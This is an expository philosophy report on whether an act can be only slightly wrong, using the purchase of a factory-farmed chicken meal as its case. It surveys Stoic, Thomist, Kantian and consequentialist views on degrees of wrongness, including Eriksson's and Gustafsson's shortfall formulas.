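# Whether an act can be only slightly wrong: degrees of moral wrongness and the case of eating animals

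## What is being asked when eating meat is called slightly wrong

Degrees of moral wrongness are the differences in seriousness that people recognise among acts they think wrong. Most people think murder is worse than car theft, and car theft worse than breaking a promise to have lunch, and they think more serious wrongs call for more guilt and blame. Hurka remarked in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (2019) that philosophers have written a great deal about what makes acts right or wrong but rather little about what makes one wrong more serious than another. This gap causes less trouble for murder, which anyone can see is grave, than for acts that people call only slightly wrong, of which eating meat is one of the most common examples.

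### One purchase and three verdicts

In the standard case, a well-off adult with good plant-based food within reach buys a factory-farmed chicken meal because she likes the taste. Each detail removes a complication. The buyer is well off and has alternatives, so she cannot plead need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* also leaves out people who have only seal to eat for miles around, or who need an egg to stay alive. She buys for taste, not to fulfill a duty to a host or follow a doctor's order. The bird comes from an industrial farm, whereas the doves and quail that Jeff McMahan recalls in *Eating meat*, which he shot for the family table as a boy in the American South, had lived wild. Chickens on industrial farms live packed together, and breeders have produced birds that grow too heavy for their bones to support. The welfare scientist John Webster said in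 1991 that such birds spend the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain.

Some people think buying meat is permissible. In Cato Unbound's *The Conscience of an Omnivore* (2020), the philosopher Aeon Skoble writes, "It is not a moral wrong to eat meat," though he agrees that animals feel pain and that their pain is the same sort of thing as ours. Skoble was answering Michael Huemer, who thinks eating meat is seriously wrong. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Huemer says we would not hesitate to call the conditions on factory farms torture if human beings had to live in them.

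Fewer writers defend the verdict "slightly wrong" in print, but many people seem to hold something like it. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) asked American professors to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant "very morally bad", 3 "somewhat morally bad" and 5 "morally neutral". Ethicists averaged 4.0, other philosophers 4.2 and professors in other departments 4.7. These averages mostly don't reflect a split between people who see nothing wrong and people who are appalled. About 60% of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the rest rated the practice as bad at all, and those who did averaged about 3 in every group. Only twelve of the 573 who returned the survey chose "very morally bad". Professors who objected to eating meat typically objected mildly, though the question was about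 habitually eating meat such as beef and pork, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to one chicken meal.

### Why the middle verdict puzzles people

It is odd to object only mildly to something said to cause great suffering. In June 2010 a reader raised this difficulty on AskPhilosophers (2010), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. The reader wrote that most people agree that causing great suffering is wicked without a special excuse, and that eating animals causes great suffering. The reader then asked what the excuse was, and whether it was that meat tastes "SO YUMMY".

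The reader's argument needs very little to get going. Nobody in the current philosophical literature denies that industrial farms make animals suffer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It also doesn't require thinking that a chicken matters as much as a person. DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism*, built a case for giving up meat on the assumption that animals have some moral status, meaning that their interests count for something in their own right. Once they count for something, a bird's weeks of pain go on one side of the scale and the difference between a chicken curry and a chickpea curry goes on the other. That does not look like a close call. (Huemer adds that if animal pain is even a little bit bad, the billions of animals make it one of the world's greatest problems, an inference that the economist Bryan Caplan rejects in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book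 Club, Part 5*.)

One response is to deny the assumption. Hsiao (2015) argues that animals lack moral status, so eating meat is not wrong, even for people who could be well nourished without it. This view doesn't support calling meat-eating slightly wrong, because if the chicken's pain does not count, buying the chicken is no more wrong than buying a turnip. And if hurting an animal is wrong only because of its effects on people, then a man who beats his dog in private, with no effect on any person, does nothing wrong, which most people can't believe.

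Calling meat-eating slightly wrong can look like a way of avoiding a choice. If the animals' suffering counts, buying meat seems a serious matter, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to object to.

The dilemma assumes that the wrongness of buying meat fully reflects the moral importance of the animal's suffering. But the purchase may be less wrong than that, depending on how much a given harm to a chicken matters and how the purchase is connected to that harm. The buyer's knowledge and difficulties may also matter, as may her uncertainty about all of these questions. A person who calls the purchase "slightly wrong" is claiming, knowingly or not, that at least one of these factors makes it less wrong, and people who agree on the phrase may disagree completely about which one.

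### The basic terms

An act is permissible if morality allows it, as with spending a free Saturday in bed. An act is wrong if morality forbids it, as with pocketing the cash from a wallet someone left in a café. On the usual understanding, every act is one or the other.

An act can be bad without being wrong. A guest who takes the largest slice of cake before the others have had any does something a little bad, yet few people would say that morality forbids it. Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of professors used a scale of goodness and badness, rather than one of rightness or permissibility, because it seemed to them simpler and more symmetrical. A professor who rated eating meat "somewhat morally bad" was therefore not saying that it is wrong.

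Two families of moral theory recur in this report. Consequentialism is the view that what you should do depends only on the value of outcomes. Suppose you could take twenty pounds from a colleague's purse and give it to a charity that would do far more good with it. A consequentialist would say you should take the money if doing so has the best results overall, counting your colleague's distress and the damage to trust in the office. Deontology is the view that some acts are forbidden even when they would do somewhat more good. A deontologist would typically say you shouldn't take the money, because it is hers, even though the charity would gain more than she would lose. But many deontologists would let you take it if a life depended on it.

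That last concession depends on the idea of a pro tanto duty, a duty that counts for or against an act with some strength but that other considerations can outweigh. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) gives an example. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and as you leave the house your mother rings to say that she has had an accident and needs a lift to the hospital. You should drive her. Your promise still counts in favour of going to lunch, but your duty to help her outweighs it.

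The idea comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971). The University of Colorado's *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* (2015) reproduces his example of breaking a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident. Ross's five basic duties are to keep promises, avoid harming others, make up for past wrongs, return favours and promote the general good. He called these "prima facie duties" but admitted that the phrase was unfortunate, because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first glance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he meant a real consideration with a certain weight, which has to be balanced against the others before reaching a final answer. "Pro tanto", Latin for "to that extent", is the less misleading label.

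So "wrong" can be ambiguous. Giving a cat a painful injection is wrong pro tanto, because it hurts her, but permissible all things considered, because it protects her from disease. Someone who calls the chicken meal wrong may mean that something counts against it, or that morality forbids it all things considered. Below, "wrong" without a qualifier has the second meaning.

### Seven things "slightly" can mean

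With these terms in hand, the sentence "buying the chicken meal is slightly wrong" comes apart into at least seven different claims:

- There is a small loss compared with the best option: things go a little worse overall than if the buyer had picked the best alternative open to her.
- The buyer breaks a weak duty, one that belongs nearer to keeping a lunch date than to not killing.
- The act is partly right and partly wrong, with something real in its favour and something real against it.
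- The act is wrong, possibly very wrong, but the buyer deserves little blame for it.
- There is a small chance of a grave wrong in an act that is most likely innocent.
- The act is bad but allowed, so that it would be better not to buy the meal although morality leaves her free to.
- The act is a borderline case, in the region where neither "wrong" nor "permissible" clearly applies.

A person can sincerely hold one of these views and reject another. A vet might be certain that chickens suffer but think that people owe them only a weak duty. An engineer might doubt that chickens feel anything, but think that if they do, paying for them to be treated as they are is appalling. Both might call eating chicken "slightly wrong". If new research convinced them that chickens feel pain much as we do, the vet would have no reason to change her verdict, because she already believed that chickens suffer.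 The engineer would have to change his to "seriously wrong", since he had said "slightly" only out of doubt that they feel anything.

Blame can also vary independently of the strength of the duty broken and the harm done. Abbate (2020) argues that people who consume factory-raised meat have a partial excuse, and are therefore only partly responsible for doing so. One could accept that and still hold that each purchase breaks a strong duty. On this view, the buyer should feel only mildly guilty, even though the wrong itself is not mild. Conversely, a buyer who believes that she is doing something dreadful, and does it out of spite, might deserve a good deal of blame for an act that in fact does very little harm.

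A small loss is also easy to confuse with a weak duty because the two often go together in ordinary life, but they don't always. In the purse example, taking the twenty pounds for charity may cause no overall loss and still break a duty of some strength. Similarly, a shopper might believe that one chicken meal makes almost no difference to any bird and still think it a substantial wrong to pay for such treatment. She would accept that buying the meal is "slightly wrong" if that means it causes a small loss, but not if it means it breaks a weak duty.

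People who think the purchase bad but allowed don't, strictly, think it wrong at all. The title of Elizabeth Harman's chapter, *Eating meat as a morally permissible moral mistake*, gives a sense of this view. Some go further and see no duty to abstain even though they detest the industry. *Veganism is Virtuous, but not Obligatory*, an online essay, grants that animals have moral worth and calls factory farming despicable, yet compares giving up animal products to building free houses for the homeless, which is admirable but goes beyond duty. A reader who agreed with the whole essay could still call the chicken meal a bit bad, but could not consistently call it a breach of even a weak duty.

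Calling the act partly right and partly wrong doesn't settle how wrong it is. The pleasure of the meal and the shopkeeper's income are real goods, but someone can grant this and still insist that the reasons against the purchase are enormously strong. Borderline cases also differ from the engineer's gamble. The engineer thinks there is an answer, and that better knowledge of chickens' minds might supply it. If the purchase is a borderline case, there may be no further fact that would settle the question, just as counting hairs more carefully wouldn't settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

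A yes-or-no poll will therefore put people who all call eating meat "slightly wrong" into different groups. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 show 48% of philosophers accepting or leaning towards the view that eating both animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 26% that only eating animal products is, and 18% that neither is. Another 13% or so gave some other answer. A philosopher who believes that eating meat breaks a weak duty would be counted with the vegetarians or vegans, while one who believes that it is bad but allowed would be counted with the omnivores. Someone who thinks it is a borderline case of wrongness could only answer "other".

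*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi 2026) reports that 4% of US adults call eating meat morally wrong, 41% call it morally acceptable and 54% say it is not a moral issue. Respondents could not answer "slightly wrong". The 4% may include people who think it a minor wrong, and the 41% may include people who think it shabby but morally permissible.

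## Whether one wrong can be smaller than another

Anyone who calls the chicken meal a small wrong assumes that some wrongs are smaller than others, and some philosophers have denied this. The Stoics, a Greek school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BCE, taught that all moral errors are equal. Two tests that Immanuel Kant proposed in the eighteenth century seem to lead to much the same result, and so does a short modern argument from the meaning of "permitted". If any of these is right, buying the chicken is either not wrong or as wrong as acts that everyone finds appalling.

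### The Stoic claim that all errors are equal

Diogenes Laertius, in *Stoic Doctrines (2)*, part of his lives of the Greek philosophers, attributes the claim that no wrong is greater than another to Zeno, his pupil Persaeus, and Chrysippus, who turned Stoicism into a system. They argued that because no true statement is truer than another and no false statement is falser than another, no deceit is greater than another, and no sin is either. They gave the example of two men outside Canopus, a town on the Egyptian coast. One is a hundred stades away (about eighteen kilometres) and the other is one stade away, but both are equally not in Canopus.

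In *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*, a dialogue attacking the Stoics, Plutarch reports their claim that a person a cubit (about half a metre) under the sea drowns just as surely as one five hundred fathoms down. The Stoics meant this as a point about people, that someone who is improving but isn't yet virtuous is still as deep in vice as anyone else. Similarly, Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition) says that a man must be either just or unjust, as a stick must be either straight or crooked.

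The Stoics extended their claim about people to acts through a view about where acts come from, which Gerson reconstructs in *Isa Ta Hamartemata* (Greek for "errors are equal"). The sage, their ideal wise person, has desires that follow reason completely. The Stoics called everyone else a fool, whose desires and reason conflict. Whatever a fool does comes from this disorder. He errs even when he does his civic duty, because he has weighed his own good against everyone's as if they were two different things. An honest mistake, such as taking Smith for Jones at a distance, isn't an error in this sense. Gerson compares wrong acts to wrong sums. Five and six are equally false answers to two plus two, even though five is closer.

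Around 46 BCE Cicero presented the doctrine that all wrong actions are equal as the third of his *Stoic Paradoxes*. The newsletter Figs in Winter describes the book as partly an exercise in rhetoric, so Cicero need not have believed everything in it. Rönnedal (2016) interprets the third paradox as the claim in his paper's title, *Transgressions Are Equal, and Right Actions Are Equal*. According to Gerson, Cicero's main argument for it is that the virtues are all equal because they are one thing, the knowledge of good and evil. Right actions come from virtue, so they are equal. Wrong actions come from vice, so they must be equal too.

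A Stoic would not have concluded that eating chicken is as bad as murder. Diogenes Laertius reports that Chrysippus and Posidonius held that there is no question of right between human beings and animals, because the two are too unlike. On this view, someone who buys chicken does the bird no injustice. But if she eats it out of greed, her greed is an error as great as any other.

Cicero did allow that one act could be worse than another. In a passage quoted in The Stand-Up Philosophers' *Stoic Paradoxes*, he wrote that a man who kills his slave sins once, but a man who kills his father sins many times, because he wrongs the person who fathered, fed and raised him. The second man, he argued, deserves a proportionately greater punishment. If one act can contain several errors, some acts can be more serious than others even though all errors are equally serious.

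But this doesn't explain why stealing an apple is a lesser wrong than killing a stranger. The obvious explanation is that the stranger loses more, and a Stoic can't easily say that. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics thought that life, health, pleasure, death and disease were neither good nor bad. They ranked life and health as "preferred", but they didn't think that losing them made anyone's life go badly. On this view the only truly bad thing in a murder is the murderer's state of mind, which makes it much easier to believe that all wrongs are equal. Someone who thinks that death and pain are bad for whoever undergoes them has no reason to accept this view.

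### Replies from the ancient world

Some Stoics also denied that all sins are equal, including Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus. Plutarch notes in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis* that Chrysippus himself wrote many things that contradict the doctrine. According to Gerson, later Stoics apparently dropped the doctrine after adopting Plato's view that the soul has several parts, which allows for degrees of wickedness.

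Some of the best replies are Cicero's. In *De Finibus*, he answers the Stoic Cato, who had argued by analogy that if none of a set of lyres is in tune, all are equally out of tune. Cicero replies that "equally" is ambiguous. It is equally true of every lyre that it is out of tune, but it doesn't follow that they are all out of tune by the same amount. In the same way, every case of greed is equally a case of greed, but some are greedier than others. The Canopus comparison has the same flaw, since both men are outside the town but one is much farther away.

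The Stoics also argued that a ship's pilot blunders just as badly if he wrecks a cargo of straw as if he wrecks a cargo of gold. In the same way, they said, beating a parent is no worse than beating a slave unjustly. Cicero objected that whom a man hits matters a great deal to his duty, while the cargo has nothing to do with steering. He added that even a pilot is more at fault for losing gold through carelessness than for losing straw.

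The Stoics also argued that all offences are equal because they come from weakness and inconsistency, which are equally great in all fools. Cicero denied that Lucius Tubulus, a notoriously corrupt judge, and Publius Scaevola, who moved to have him condemned, were equally weak and inconsistent. Even if they had been, he argued, one man's offence could have been worse because it concerned a much more important matter.

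Plutarch objected that Stoics did not act as if everyone short of a sage were equally wicked, as they claimed. They refused even to speak to some of these people, but trusted others with their money, elected them to office and let them marry their daughters. Plutarch thought that a person making progress towards virtue was more like a swimmer close to the harbour than a drowned man.

This objection is strong but not decisive. The Stoics could say that one fool is nearer to wisdom than another, and so a safer son-in-law, while both are equally guilty. Gerson gives roughly this account of moral progress. On that account, the Stoics allowed that people differ in their distance from wisdom but denied that this affects their guilt.

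### Aquinas on graver and lighter sins

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought the Stoics had misunderstood what kind of lack a sin is. In *Of The Comparison Of One Sin With Another*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he agreed with them that a sin is a lack of the order that reason should give to an action. Some lacks are total. A man is no less dead the day after his death than a year later, and once a shade has shut out all the light from a house, a second shade won't make it any darker. Aquinas compared sin instead to sickness, which is a partial lack of the body's proper balance. A sick person must keep some of that balance to stay alive, so one person can be sicker than another.

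Aquinas compared sin to sickness, which can be more or less severe. He argued that even a sinner retains some order of reason, since otherwise there would be no action left to be sinful. How wrong a sin is therefore depends on how far the sinner has strayed from reason.

*Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, considers the argument that sinning is like stepping over a line, where the distance makes no difference. In court, for example, it may not matter whether a trespasser went one pace over the boundary or fifty. Aquinas replied that crossing such a line is bad only because somebody has forbidden it, so going further doesn't make it worse, but departing from virtue is bad in itself, so a greater departure is a greater evil. He also said that if the correct answer to a sum is 3, someone who answers 5 is less wrong than someone who answers 100.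 Gerson, on the Stoics' behalf, says the opposite, and each is partly right. Neither answer is true, but a grocer who charges for 100 eggs instead of three harms the customer more than one who charges for five.

Aquinas holds that the gravity of a sin depends first on what it attacks. Possessions exist for the sake of human beings, and human beings are directed towards God. Theft is therefore less grave than murder, and murder is less grave than blasphemy or unbelief, much as a disease near the heart is more dangerous than one elsewhere. The victim's identity also matters. It is worse to wrong a relative than a stranger. It is also worse to wrong a ruler than a private citizen, because more people suffer for it.

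Harm also makes a sin graver, most directly when the sinner intends it. Harm he foresees but does not intend makes it graver indirectly. Aquinas's example is a man on his way to a sexual liaison who takes a short cut through a field and knowingly tramples the crops. He does not want to damage them, but he wants the liaison enough not to go round.

The buyer of the chicken meal resembles the man in the field. She doesn't want any bird to suffer, but she knows that birds do, and she buys the meal because she likes the taste. If the suffering were a harm of the relevant kind, it would make her act graver. But Aquinas's ranking has no place for animals between possessions and people, and he would presumably have put the chicken with the possessions. Someone could use his scheme to conclude that her act is slightly wrong, but only by ranking the bird lower than most critics of factory farming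 would accept.

Aquinas also distinguished mortal from venial sin. On his view, a mortal sin destroys the love of God and neighbour that keeps the soul alive, while a venial sin is a disorder that leaves this love in place. The difference between a living soul and a dead one is all-or-nothing, but Aquinas didn't infer that all mortal sins are equally grave, and he considered blasphemy worse than murder.

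*Of Venial And Mortal Sin*, another part of the *Summa Theologiae*, describes a venial sin as a sin only in an imperfect sense, because the person who commits it neither does what the law forbids nor omits what it prescribes. He acts "beside the law" and not against it. Taken strictly, then, a venial sin is closer to the guest's taking the largest slice of cake, and is not a small wrong at the bottom of the same scale.

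The Catholic theologian Germain Grisez found this hard to reconcile with familiar cases. He argues in *Christian Moral Principles* that stealing even a very small amount is unfair, and that it is difficult to see how acting unfairly can be compatible with loving what is good. By the same reasoning, if paying for the way the bird lived is unfair to the bird, it isn't obvious that buying one cheap chicken dinner merely falls short rather than being forbidden.

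### Over six feet, and how far over

A surviving version of the Stoic argument leaves out the sages and fools. In this version, if every act is either permitted or wrong, then no wrong act is more wrong than another.

In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka accepts the conclusion and argues that it is harmless. He compares wrongness with height. People can be more or less tall. If we draw a line at six feet, being over it doesn't come in degrees, since a person either is over six feet or isn't. But how far over the line someone is does come in degrees. A woman of six feet ten is well over it, and a woman of six feet one is only just over it.

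The features that make acts wrong correspond to tallness, being wrong corresponds to being over six feet, and being seriously wrong corresponds to being far over. Hurka concedes that murder isn't "more wrong" than breaking a lunch date, and says instead that it is more seriously wrong. All he needs is a moral theory in which the features that make acts wrong vary in strength, and Ross's theory of pro tanto duties is his model. (How to measure the seriousness of an act that breaks one duty and fulfils another is a further question, on which he thinks reasonable people can differ.)

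Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, thinks Hurka's concession is unnecessary because rightness and wrongness come in degrees. Their disagreement is partly about how the word "wrong" works, and Hurka's argument holds on either view.

Formal logic gives him some support. Rönnedal tests the Stoic paradox in a system of deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with words like "ought" and "forbidden". In this system, an act is forbidden if nobody does it in any of the best possible worlds. So every act is either forbidden or not, just as the modern argument requires. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the best you neither steal an apple nor kill your partner, in the next you steal the apple, and in the worst you kill your partner. Both acts are forbidden, because neither happens in the best world. But stealing the apple is still better than killing your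 partner, because the world with the theft is better than the world with the killing.

Rönnedal can prove that *refraining* from one forbidden act is exactly as good as refraining from another. This follows from his definitions because the best worlds contain neither act. The claim sounds nearly as odd as the Stoic doctrine, but it allows one of the acts to be far worse than the other. He admits that the Stoics probably meant that the acts themselves are equally bad, which he can't prove. His system allows degrees of wrongdoing but not degrees of doing right.

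So the modern argument fails. It shows that "not permitted" has no degrees, but someone can accept that and still say that murder is worse than car theft.

The height analogy alone is not enough to answer the Stoics, because they could agree that some people are further over the line and still think that this doesn't matter. The operator of a fairground ride that bars anyone over six feet has no reason to care whether a person he turns away is six feet one or six feet ten. We also need a reason to think that morality isn't like the fairground ride. Hurka points out that a murderer deserves more guilt and punishment than someone who missed a lunch. A Stoic who really thinks the two equally guilty won't accept this as evidence. But he defends his view by insisting that the murder victim has lost nothing good, which is much stranger than believing that some wrongs are worse than others.

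### Kant's two tests

Hurka's analogy works only if something that comes in amounts underlies the line, and Kant's moral theory may have nothing like that. In one of Kant's tests, a person imagines everyone acting on her maxim, the principle on which she acts. Suppose she gets what she wants by making promises she doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe a promise, and she couldn't get anything by making one. Kant concluded that a world in which everyone acts on this maxim is self-contradictory, so acting on it is wrong. His other test forbids treating a person merely as a means, as if she were a tool with no purposes of her own.

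Neither test seems to allow for degrees. A situation either contains a contradiction or doesn't, and Hurka notes that if you treat someone even a little as an end, you aren't treating her *merely* as a means. So, on a straightforward reading, every act that fails has the same defect to the same extent. A lying promise to have lunch would be as serious as a murder and would deserve the same punishment, which for Kant would presumably be death. Hurka, who cites Calder's *Kant and Degrees of Wrongness* (2005) on degrees, considers the inability to make such distinctions a serious objection to Kant's view.

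Kant did think that a person can be more or less responsible for what she does, depending on the obstacles she faced. This helps us decide how much to blame her, but not whether one wrong can be smaller than another, because a lunch liar and a murderer could both act calmly and under no pressure.

A Kantian could better reply that the tests only identify which acts are wrong, and that the seriousness of a wrong depends on how much it damages the victim's power to run her own life. Murder is worse than a lie about lunch because it ends all the victim's decisions rather than spoiling one. This reply keeps the Kantian idea that a person's capacity to choose is what matters, and it fits Hurka's analogy because this kind of damage comes in amounts. It also means that the contradiction in the maxim no longer explains how bad murder is, but that seems acceptable given the alternative.

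Other theories allow some degrees but not others. Ross let duties conflict and then weighed them. Alan Donagan, defending Henry Sidgwick's idea of what a coherent deontology must look like, preferred duties with exceptions built in, so that they never conflict. Such a duty might forbid killing an innocent person unless this will save at least twenty others. Hurka grants that such a theory can treat murder as worse than promise-breaking, because one duty can be stronger than another. But suppose that one doctor kills a patient to save five people and another kills a patient to save two. Both have broken the same duty, neither has met its exception, and no other duty applies, so the theory has to treat the killings as equally serious, though most people would think the second at least somewhat worse.

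Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating persons merely as means, so by itself it doesn't forbid anything done to a chicken. If it were extended to animals, it might permit keeping a hen on a smallholding whose keeper looks after her partly for her own sake, and it would surely forbid factory farming. However, it would put factory farming in the same class as every other case of using someone merely as a means, including enslaving a human being. To call factory farming a lesser wrong, a Kantian would need some measure of how much the bird loses and would have to decide how that compares with what a person loses.

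## Measuring a wrong by how far it falls short of the best option

A consequentialist can weigh the bird's loss against the diner's gain because the theory ranks acts by the value of their outcomes. On the traditional version, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would have had better results, and otherwise it is wrong. This makes almost everything people do wrong, since someone who spends an evening watching television could nearly always have done more good. Eriksson (1996) accepts this result in *Utilitarianism för syndare* ("Utilitarianism for Sinners"), but objects that utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's happiness or well-being equally, draws no further distinctions among these wrong acts, although some are much worse than others and some are hardly wrong at all.

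### The shortfall formula

The simplest remedy is to measure how much value the agent threw away:

wrongness of an act = value of the best available act − value of the act done

Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, illustrates this with three options whose outcomes are worth 100, 99 and 0. The first has a wrongness of 0, the second of 1 and the third of 100. The best act always scores 0, so the formula agrees with traditional consequentialism about which acts are right. It adds that the third act is not just worse than the second but a great deal worse. (The sizes matter, and not only the order, to anyone who has to choose between a certain small wrong and a chance of a big one.)

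Suppose that the best option is a lunch of chickpea curry, with an outcome worth 100, and that the outcome of a chicken meal is worth 99 after we count the bird's pain, the buyer's pleasure and the shop's takings. Buying the chicken is then slightly wrong in the first of the seven senses, because its outcome is only slightly worse than the best one. If the outcome of the chicken meal is worth 0, buying it is seriously wrong. The formula does not determine which of these numbers is right.

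A rival measure uses ratios. John Stuart Mill wrote that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and on a literal reading, an act that produces half as much happiness as the best alternative is half right. Eriksson challenges this with an example of three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann produces 10 units of value when she could have produced 100, Ben produces 10 when he could have produced 11, and Cal produces 100 when he could have produced 101. Ann's act is the worst. Ben's and Cal's seem equally wrong, because each falls one unit short, but a ratio would make Ben's act about nine times as bad as Cal's. Ratios also make no sense when every option leaves the world worse off.

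The formula compares an act with the best option, not with how things were before. A woman who gives £10 to a charity when she could easily have given £1,000 improves the world but still falls well short of the best option. A pilot who can only choose which of two fields to crash in scores 0 by picking the one with fewer people, however many die.

### When the better act is hard to do

Two people can fall equally far short of the best option even if one could have done better with almost no effort and the other only by giving up his life. Tersman (1995), reviewing Eriksson's doctoral thesis, quotes a case from the philosopher Harald Ofstad. Three soldiers are on an exercise when one notices a grenade about to explode. If he does nothing, he will probably survive and the other two will die. If he throws himself on it, he will save them and die. Ofstad thought it absurd that the soldier has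 a duty to throw himself on it, though utilitarianism seems to imply that he does. If he does nothing, two people die instead of one, so he falls short by one life. Someone who could have saved a stranger by pressing a button, but couldn't be bothered, falls short by the same amount.

Eriksson still holds that the soldier acts wrongly, but he considers the wrong smaller. He suggests that since it isn't wrong to fail to do something you can't do, it is only slightly wrong to fail to do something you were barely able to do.

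We can turn this into a formula by giving each option a number for how easy it is, from 0 for impossible to 1 for no trouble at all. (Eriksson calls these numbers degrees of difficulty, which Gustafsson points out is backwards.) Easiness here means how easily the agent can bring herself to choose the act, not how likely she is to succeed. Falling on a grenade, for example, counts as difficult because it is hard to choose, even though anyone can physically do it.

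Eriksson admits that he has no analysis of difficulty and has never seen one, but he rules out equating it with what the agent loses by acting. Those losses already count in the value of the outcome, so counting them again as difficulty would give her interests extra weight. The buyer of the chicken meal therefore cannot count the pleasure of the taste again as difficulty. She can say that a craving or a lifelong habit makes the chickpea curry hard to choose, though effort may only excuse a wrong rather than make it smaller.

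Eriksson's formula for how wrong an act is multiplies the value lost by not doing a better act by the easiness of the better act, then divides by the easiness of the act actually done. Suppose a man does something worth 10, with an easiness of 0.5, when he could have done something worth 100. If the better act was very hard, with an easiness of 0.1, his wrongness is 90 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, which is 18. If the better act was easy, at 0.9, his wrongness is 162, nine times as great for the same loss of value.

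When there are several better acts, Eriksson compares the agent's act with whichever of them gives it the highest score. He had first compared every act only with the best one, until Tersman pointed out a problem. Suppose the best act is worth 100 but almost impossible (0.01), another is worth 99 and almost unavoidable (0.9), and the agent does a third, worth nothing (0.09). Her act scores about 11 when compared with the best act. But even a very lazy person could have done the act worth 99, and compared with that one, her act scores 990. Eriksson likens this to overpaying for a garden gnome, where how bad the deal was depends on the alternative that makes it look most foolish.

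### A rescuer who comes out worse than a bystander

Tersman then presented a case that the new formula handles badly, and Gustafsson discusses it. The numbers below are Tersman's. To make them concrete, we can treat them as lives saved by a rescuer who can take a hard route, take an almost unbearable one, or stay at home.

| Option | Lives saved | Easiness | Wrongness (Eriksson) | Wrongness without the division |
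|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard route | 101 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost unbearable route | 100 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0.899 | about 11.2 | 10.1 |

On Eriksson's formula, a rescuer who saves 100 people at terrible personal effort does something nearly nine times as wrong as someone who stays at home and saves nobody. The rescuer let only one more person die than she had to, but the formula divides by 0.001, which multiplies her score by 1,000.

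Gustafsson concludes that an act's own easiness should not affect how wrong it is. He proposes three conditions that any consequentialist measure should meet:

- Dominance: of two acts open to someone in the same situation, the one with better results is never the more wrong.
- Supervenience: if two acts open to someone in the same situation have equally good results, they are equally wrong.
- Continuity: we can always improve an act's results by an amount small enough that no act in the situation becomes much more or much less wrong.

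Tersman's case violates the first condition. Gustafsson thinks that a theory without this condition would keep little of consequentialism, because the act with better results comes closer to what consequentialists consider the whole aim of morality.

Eriksson's formula also breaks the second. Suppose the best act is worth 100, with an easiness of 0.5, and two others are worth 10 each, one easy (0.9) and one hard (0.1). The easy one scores 50 for wrongness and the hard one 450. Eriksson told Gustafsson that he was happy with this, because someone who takes extra trouble to do wrong does something worse. This has some appeal. Many people would think worse of a man who drives through the snow for a factory-farmed chicken, past a café that serves a good chickpea curry, than of a man who takes the same chicken off the nearest shelf, even if the results were equally bad. Gustafsson replies that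 such reactions have nothing to do with consequences. Taking trouble to do wrong may be evil, and taking trouble over something that turns out badly may be sad, but neither makes the outcome worse.

He also argues that a consequentialist can't drop supervenience and keep the other two conditions. Take the two equally good acts that scored 450 and 50, and improve the results of the first by a tiny amount. Its results are now better, so by dominance it can't be more wrong than the second. The gap of 400 has to close at once, so at least one of the scores must jump by 200 or more, which continuity forbids. Eriksson's formula satisfies continuity, so he has to give up dominance as well and accept the verdict on the rescuer.

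If we drop the division, an act's score is the value lost multiplied by the easiness of the better act. The rescuer who saves 100 then scores 0.1, the one who stays at home scores 10.1, and the two equally good acts both score 45. Gustafsson thinks this is a modest extension of what consequentialists already believe. They have always ignored better acts that were impossible, and his version gives a better act more weight the easier it was.

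Weighting by easiness still gives an implausible result in the grenade case. Tersman asks us to imagine that someone has lied to the soldier, telling him the grenade is harmless. It is easy to lie down on a grenade you believe is harmless, so on this view the deceived soldier does far more wrong by staying where he is than a soldier who knows the truth. Tersman raised this objection against an earlier argument in Eriksson's thesis, that people have no duty to make sacrifices they can't bring themselves to make, but it applies equally to the formulas. A consequentialist can answer that the deceived soldier isn't to blame, because he didn't know. But anyone who separates wrongness from blame in this way could do the same for the soldier who knew, and then the measure of wrongness wouldn't need to include easiness.

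### Missing an easy improvement

Another of Tersman's cases persuaded Gustafsson to revise the simpler formula too. Suppose a woman does nothing, with an outcome worth 0, when she could have done something worth 1,000 with an easiness of 0.5. On the simpler formula, her wrongness is 500. Now add an almost effortless option worth 500, with an easiness of 0.99. Comparing her act with this option gives 495, but the formula uses the larger figure, so her wrongness is still 500. Yet doing nothing seems worse when she could so easily have done half the good.

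Gustafsson (2012) had at first rejected this intuition in *Om konsekventialism med grader av fel* ("On Consequentialism with Degrees of Wrongness"). Suppose you stay at home when you could have gone to the cinema or to the football, and missing the film is the greater loss. He argued that staying at home is no worse than it would have been if the football had not been an option, because you couldn't have gone to both. He added that the case was borderline. If the extra option had been worth 506, the simpler formula would also have given a higher score.

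By 2016 he had changed his mind. His later formula goes through the lost value one unit at a time, scores how easily the agent could have done something that secured at least that much, and adds up the scores to get the act's wrongness. If only the hard option is available, all 1,000 units have an easiness of 0.5, so the wrongness is 500. If the easy option is available too, the first 500 units have an easiness of 0.99 and the other 500 have an easiness of 0.5, so the wrongness is 495 + 250 = 745.

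This also answers Gustafsson's own earlier objection. Adding the two missed opportunities would give 495 + 500 = 995, which counts some of the lost value twice. The area formula counts each unit once, based on the easiest way the woman could have brought it about. Gustafsson explains the higher score by saying that she had two obligations, to bring about at least 1,000 units and to bring about at least 500, and that the extra option made the second much easier to meet.

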